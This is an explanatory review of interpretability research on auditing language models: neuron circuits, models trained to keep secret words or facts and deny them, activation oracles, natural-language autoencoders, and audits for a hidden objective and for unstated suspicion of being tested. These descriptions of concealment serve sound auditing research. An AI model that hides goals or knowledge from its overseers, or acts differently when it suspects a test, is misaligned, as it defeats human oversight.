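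In the 0.6B model, they found latents that affected decisions about what to do with a memory, but none with a detectable effect on extracting facts or answering from them. Latents for those tasks appeared only in the 4B model. They argue from the high match that poor transcoders can't explain this difference. The match makes a gross failure less likely, but agreement on the top token doesn't show that the transcoders use the same steps as the model. The small model may also extract facts mainly through attention, which the circuit tracing leaves fixed.

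### Circuits made of the model's own neurons

Transcoders might not be necessary if the model's neurons already gave small circuits. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B with sentences such as "The parents", which the model should continue with "are" rather than "is". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on this choice, kept the top ones, and set all the others to their average values. Two scores measure the result:

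faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(none)] / [m(model) − m(none)]

completeness = [m(rest) − m(none)] / [m(model) − m(none)]

Here m is the model's preference for the correct verb over the wrong one, "none" means that every neuron is set to its average value, and "rest" means that only the circuit's neurons are. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. This completeness differs from that of an attribution graph, where higher is better. If the preference is 4 in the full model, 0 for "none", 3.8 with only the circuit and 0.2 for "rest", faithfulness is 0.95 and completeness is 0.05.

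About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores, and SAE latents gave no sparser circuits. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because they treated the entries of the MLP's output as neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the values inside the MLP, just before the final matrix mixes them, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The nonlinear function acts on each of these values separately, which favours distinct roles for them. A better method for estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap with SAE latents.

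A repeat of the Dallas experiment in Llama 3.1 8B found small groups of neurons that represented steps such as going from a city to its state. Changing these neurons altered the answer, so the unstated fact could be found without training a dictionary. Neurons are also exact parts of the model, so a neuron circuit has no reconstruction error.

A small circuit of neurons can still be hard to interpret, because neurons often respond to several unrelated things. On the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoder latents were considerably more interpretable than neurons at comparable levels of sparsity and error. The main neuron results also concern grammar, which is a simpler task than most questions about what a model knows. The improved ranking method holds attention patterns fixed too, so it doesn't explain why information moves between tokens any better than transcoders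 do.

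## Secrets a model was trained to keep

When Claude 3.5 Haiku named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, it represented Texas internally without writing the word, but it had not been trained to hide the state. Auditors worry more about a model that uses a fact and denies knowing it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to do this. Because they had chosen the secrets, they could check whether a tool helped an auditor find them.

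### Three families of secret-keepers

Each Taboo model gives hints about one secret word ("gold", "moon" or "cloud") and responds to guesses, but never writes the word. The word doesn't appear in the training data either, so the model has to infer it from the hints it learns to give.

Each of the two User Gender models answers as if the user were a particular gender. When a user asks how much iron they need, one model recommends the usual amount for women and the other recommends the usual amount for men. If the user asks "What is my gender?", both models reply that they can't determine it.

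The Secret Side Constraint model receives its secret in the prompt, which pairs an ordinary question with a base64-encoded instruction, such as to write the answer as a telegram. The model follows the instruction but refuses to decode or repeat it.

| Family | Starting model | Examples that teach the secret | Examples that teach hiding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | Gemma 2 9B | 300 | 150 |
| User Gender | Gemma 2 9B | 500 | 225 |
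| Side Constraint | Llama 3.3 70B | 43,092 | 5,000 |

Cywiński and colleagues also mixed in ordinary chat, with ten times as many turns as the examples that taught the secrets.

### Checking that the models use what they deny

If a tool finds no trace of a secret, the model may never have learned it. Cywiński and colleagues therefore gave each model a task it could do well only by using its secret. They asked the Taboo models to think of any word and give an obvious hint, and GPT-4 rated how clearly 1,000 hints pointed to the secret word. The User Gender models answered 400 two-option questions whose correct answer depended on the user's gender, for example which sex chromosomes the user has. The Side Constraint model had to follow 20 encoded instructions absent from its training data.

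The untuned models scored at or near chance. The trained models did about as well as an untuned model given the secret in its prompt. So the secrets affect what the trained models write, and a tool that fails to find one has missed information the model uses.

### Turning activations into words

The simplest readout, the logit lens, applies the model's final rescaling and output matrix to an activation from a middle layer to get token probabilities. This can reveal a word that later layers suppress. A similar method instead lists the tokens whose input vectors have the highest cosine similarity with the activation.

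Cywiński and colleagues also ran public SAEs, which other researchers had trained on the untuned models. Many latents are active on any token and most have nothing to do with the secret, so the team ranked them by

score(f) = [(1/|S|) × Σ a_f(i)] × log(1/d_f)

S is the chosen set of tokens, a_f(i) is the activation of latent f on token i, and d_f is the share of tokens in general text on which f fires. The first factor raises the score of strongly active latents, and the second raises the score of rare ones. Suppose a latent for punctuation has an average activation of 20 and fires on a tenth of all tokens. With natural logarithms, its score is 20 × 2.3 = 46. A latent for gold that has an average activation of 8 but fires on one token in 10,000 ranks higher, with a score of 8 × 9.2 = 74.

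The top latents were presented either as written descriptions or as the tokens closest to each latent's direction. In one example from the "gold" model, five of the top 50 descriptions mention gold. Another latent was described as "terms related to yellow fever and associated viruses", but its closest tokens were all versions of the word "yellow", which were a better clue to "gold" than the description.

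The researchers chose to read the Taboo models at the markers that open the model's reply, the User Gender models at the first-person pronouns in the user's message, and the Side Constraint models at the encoded instruction. They picked the layers for the two Gemma families by testing, and used layer 50 for Llama because it was the only one with a public SAE. These choices draw on knowledge of the kind of secret involved. An auditor who didn't suspect that a model had inferred the user's gender would have no particular reason to read the pronouns.

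### A smaller model as the auditor

Each auditor was a language model smaller than the one it audited, because people may one day have to check systems more capable than any model they trust. Gemma 3 4B audited the Taboo and User Gender models. Llama 3.1 8B audited the Side Constraint model because Llama can't decode base64 and so couldn't read the instruction directly from the prompt.

In each trial the auditor was given one prompt and the reply, with or without a readout, and was told what kind of secret to look for. It made one guess at the Taboo word or the user's gender, and five guesses at the hidden instruction. GPT-4 rated how similar each of the five was in meaning to the real instruction, and only the highest rating counted. The Side Constraint scores are therefore average similarities, not shares of correct answers.

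The small auditors performed poorly on long lists, so the team split some of the work into steps. For User Gender, the auditor first discarded SAE latents unrelated to gender. For Side Constraint, it filtered the evidence at each position, guessed words, removed those connected to the conversation and assembled an instruction from the rest. A person or a stronger model could probably do this in one step.

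### Results on ordinary requests

Ordinary requests included asking a Taboo model for a hint and asking a User Gender model how to sit properly at a desk. The table gives the auditor's scores in per cent. The figures in brackets are from a control in which the readout came from the untuned model.

| What the auditor saw | Taboo | Side Constraint | User Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 42.1 | 23.7 | 51.8 |
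| With logit lens tokens | 84.0 (19.4) | 18.5 (13.3) | 68.2 (51.5) |
| With most similar tokens | 85.1 (29.9) | 48.8 (27.4) | 55.7 (49.3) |
| With SAE descriptions | 62.4 (19.0) | 19.9 (6.0) | 85.4 (50.0) |
| With SAE tokens | 84.7 (8.9) | 35.0 (14.2) | 57.6 (42.4) |

SAE latents and direct token readouts both helped the auditor. For Taboo, every token readout doubled the auditor's success rate, and the SAE did no better than these readouts, which need no dictionary.

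The control shows that the gain came from the trained model. Readouts from the untuned model helped the auditor little or not at all, and for Taboo they made it perform worse, because irrelevant tokens distracted it from the hints in the reply. The main exception was Side Constraint, where similar tokens gave a small gain because Llama can decode some base64 without extra training.

Cywiński and colleagues conclude that tokens help more than written descriptions of latents because the secrets are specific words and descriptions tend to be broad. This fits the Taboo and Side Constraint results, but for User Gender the SAE descriptions scored 85.4 per cent and the SAE tokens 57.6. User Gender has only two possible answers, so a broad description that mentions women or men is specific enough. The token lists often contained words for both genders, and for the "male" model the similarity method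 frequently ranked female words higher. The descriptions' lead over the direct token readouts may also be partly due to the filtering step, which only the SAE methods had.

No readout was best for every family. For example, logit lens tokens lowered the Side Constraint score, while the most similar tokens doubled it. The similar tokens show Llama decoding the base64 instruction piece by piece. At the piece that completes the word "demonstrate", that word appears strongly in the list. Between such points, the list mostly contains words from the conversation. The SAE gives a cleaner signal, but only if it has a latent for the word, and the latent's description may still be too vague to identify the word.

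### A refusal leaves nothing to read

Cywiński and colleagues also asked the models for their secrets directly, in many different ways. The models usually refused.

| What the auditor saw | Taboo | Side Constraint | User Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| With logit lens tokens | 4.1 | 21.4 | 66.2 |
| With most similar tokens | 2.8 | 52.2 | 57.9 |
| With SAE descriptions | 1.4 | 26.3 | 87.0 |
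| With SAE tokens | 2.9 | 42.5 | 60.7 |
| Best method using only inputs and outputs | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |

Methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs did best, scoring over 90 per cent for Side Constraint and User Gender.

The Taboo results show the main limit of reading activations, which is that a secret can be found only when it is present in them. The auditor found the word from token readouts about 85 per cent of the time when the models were asked for hints, but no more than about 4 per cent of the time when they were asked directly. The models still know the word, but they can refuse without using it. Cywiński and colleagues conclude that the secret is present in the activations in only a fraction of these replies. If "gold" were active in 5 per cent of refusals and the auditor found it in 85 per cent of those, the success rate would be about 4 per cent.

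A better dictionary can't reveal a secret that the model isn't using. A latent that never activates has an average activation of zero, so its score is zero however rare it is. A latent for the capital of Mongolia would likewise be inactive while a model corrects a French recipe, but a latent for a secret can stay inactive even when the question is about the secret. Auditors can instead ask for something that requires the secret, such as a hint. However, they have to guess which requests will make the model use knowledge they don't know it has, and the reply to a good request may give the secret away by itself. In the Taboo case, the hints alone were enough to identify the secret 42 per cent of the time.

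Direct questions hardly worsened the readouts for the other two families, probably because the team took them at the encoded instruction and the user's pronouns, which both come before the reply. In these models a token's activation can't depend on later text, so what the model computes at those tokens is already in place before it starts to refuse. At the markers that start a Taboo reply, the model prepares what to write next, and if that is an apology, the activations there need only represent the apology.

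### A correction to the first draft

For an earlier draft of their paper, Cywiński and colleagues trained the Taboo and User Gender models without unrelated chat. They report in a footnote that this biased the models' activations towards the secrets, which made internal methods unrealistically effective on Taboo. A model trained only on hints about gold may represent gold on almost any text, including its own refusals. Adding ordinary chat to the training data taught the models to keep the secret out of unrelated conversations.

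According to the abstract, the logit lens and SAEs still gave the best results for Taboo. This is true for requests for hints, but the team didn't test the special input-output methods on those. On direct questions, the best input-output method scored 7.2 per cent and the logit lens scored 4.1 per cent.

The correction matters for any test with artificial secrets, because the training that plants a secret can also make it unusually easy to see. The final models may still have this fault to some extent. Each learned its secret in a single, short round of training, and Cywiński and colleagues expect that secrets from a real product's longer training could be spread more widely through the model. They also acknowledge that a person or a capable model could uncover these secrets through a longer conversation, so the experiment doesn't establish that auditors need special tools.

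### Asking another model about the activations

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) train a copy of the language model to accept activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. The user puts the activations in place of some dummy tokens and then asks a question such as "What is the secret word in this text?"

Inside the oracle, after its second layer, each activation v is added to the vector h that the oracle has computed for the dummy token:

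h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

Scaling v to the length of h gives activations from different layers similar lengths. It also discards their original lengths, so the oracle receives only their directions.

Training used about a million examples. In 600,000, the oracle was given activations from a stretch of text and had to predict the words before or after it. Another 336,000 were yes-or-no questions, for instance about sentiment or whether a statement was true, and the remaining 64,000 were about the instructions a chatbot had received. None of the activations came from a model trained to keep a secret.

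On direct questions to the secret-keeping models, the oracle found the Taboo word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier internal method. It scored 59 per cent on Side Constraint, compared with 52, and also beat the SAE descriptions on User Gender. It matched or exceeded the best input-output methods on Taboo and User Gender, but was far behind their 96.8 per cent on Side Constraint.

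The Taboo result suggests that refusals contain more information about the word than the earlier readouts could show. But some of the gain may come from differences between the tests. The oracle has 9 billion parameters and received activations from the whole prompt, while the earlier readouts covered a few tokens and went through a 4-billion-parameter auditor. Karvonen and colleagues also describe 20 Taboo models, whereas the earlier figures are averages over three.

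Even at 21 per cent, about four in five of the oracle's answers are wrong. Karvonen and colleagues report that it often answers even when its confidence is low, because it wasn't trained to express uncertainty. It also doesn't show how it reached an answer, whereas researchers can at least inspect examples of text that activate an SAE latent.

An oracle can also appear to read a model's knowledge when it only reconstructs the prompt and draws inferences from it. If the activations reveal that the prompt was a film review full of complaints, the oracle can infer that the review is negative, as any reader of the review could. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists this as a reason such tools are hard to evaluate.

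Asking about facts that don't appear in the prompt is one way to exclude this shortcut. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on invented biographies of 100 people, including details such as each person's favourite food and sport. They gave the oracle activations from a prompt that contained only the person's name. For the open models, the oracle answered about 14 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 5 per cent for the same model without oracle training. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the figure was 35 per cent. The open models answered more than 80 per cent when asked directly, so the oracle recovered only a small part of what they could state.

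This may be another case of knowledge the model hasn't activated, since reading a name doesn't require it to work out the person's favourite food. The knowledge was also fragile, because the models did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the same questions. In a related experiment by other researchers, linear probes reached only 25 per cent, so the oracle's 14 per cent may be less of a failure than it looks.

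### Descriptions that have to rebuild the activation

Anyone training an activation oracle needs questions with known answers, the same limitation that truth probes face. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid it by borrowing the goal of an SAE. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a written description z. A second copy, the reconstructor, turns the description back into an activation. Training both copies together minimises

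‖h − R(z)‖²

where R is the reconstructor. The text takes the place of an SAE's latents. A description can combine ideas freely, so it isn't limited to a fixed dictionary. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents this readability as the advantage over SAEs and attribution graphs, whose outputs researchers still have to interpret.

The formula doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so two copies of a model could in principle develop a private code. To discourage this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both copies on ordinary summaries of text, then penalise the verbalizer for drifting too far during later training. The copies explain 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in the activations after the first step, and 60 to 80 per cent when training is finished.

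The descriptions contain false statements. For a text about a historical dynasty, a description may name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that these errors usually fit the text's theme. The training objective probably allows them, since a description that names the wrong king from the right dynasty may lead the reconstructor to nearly the same activation as a correct description. The researchers recommend looking for themes instead of details, and trusting claims more if they recur over several neighbouring tokens.

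The researchers also repeated the rhyming experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model than Haiku, using the same opening line about grabbing a carrot. The description at the end of the line mentioned a rabbit several times, which suggests that the model had already planned the rhyme. It also referred to a heading, "Foolish poetry!", that wasn't in the prompt. To test whether the model had planned the rhyme, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activation. When they made this change strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the edit worked only about half the time.

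### Hidden objectives and audits before release

A secret word is much simpler than a hidden goal. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it, for what they called an auditing game, in which investigators try to find out what is wrong with a model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the same model to automated auditing agents. Agents with a natural-language autoencoder were better at identifying the root cause of the model's behaviour than agents with the comparison tools.

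These agents could succeed without access to the data that had made the model misaligned, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues contrast this with earlier work. The difference affects how much an SAE adds, because investigators who have the training data can search it for suspicious documents, and a latent that points them to the right topic may only save them time. They can also train the SAE on those documents. An outside auditor will often have neither the data nor a tool trained on it.

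Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on a related task with six models they had trained to give bad advice on medicine, finance or extreme sports. An auditing agent received the oracle's descriptions of how the activations had changed during training. The agent scored 2 out of 5 on average, which means it identified the subject of the training but did not detect that the advice was bad. An earlier method that also compares activations did equally well, and both scored slightly higher than agents that could only talk to the models.

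Anthropic used natural-language autoencoders in real audits before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The autoencoders' descriptions suggested that the model had assumed the user was a native speaker of that language. This led the researchers to training data in which the prompts had been translated into English but the replies had not. The descriptions also contained invented details, but these did little harm here because the team could check the explanation against the data.

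It is harder to check whether a model suspects that it is being tested without saying so, because nobody can observe the right answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions mentioned testing more often for test conversations than for real ones, and less often after they made the tests more realistic. They conclude that the method can identify unstated suspicion. However, the results would look similar if the verbalizer detected from the activations that the text resembled a test, whether or not the model used this to decide what to do. Editing the activation would help to distinguish these possibilities.

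Anthropic's researchers still study SAEs. Their *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary work from June, includes a post on turn-averaged SAEs and describes SAEs as a valuable tool.

### Words that a model is ready to use

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, which record how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Bownds (2026) explains in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* that the lens finds the concepts a model is ready to put into words by measuring an activation's effect on later output, averaged over many contexts. The ordinary logit lens instead applies the model's last step directly to the activation, skipping the layers in between.

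The researchers call the resulting set of representations the J-space. According to Anthropic's summary, the model can use its contents for many purposes. For example, once "France" is active there, the model can name the country's capital, currency or continent. This makes the J-space a promising place to look for unstated steps in reasoning, such as Texas in the Dallas example. An ordinary SAE dictionary might well fail to capture J-space patterns, because they are smaller in magnitude than other representations and SAE training favours strong features.

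The J-space records only part of what a model knows. When the researchers prevented Claude from using it, Claude lost what they call higher-order cognitive functions but still conversed normally. Recalling simple facts mostly doesn't involve the J-space, so a model may know a fact even if an auditor finds no trace of it there.
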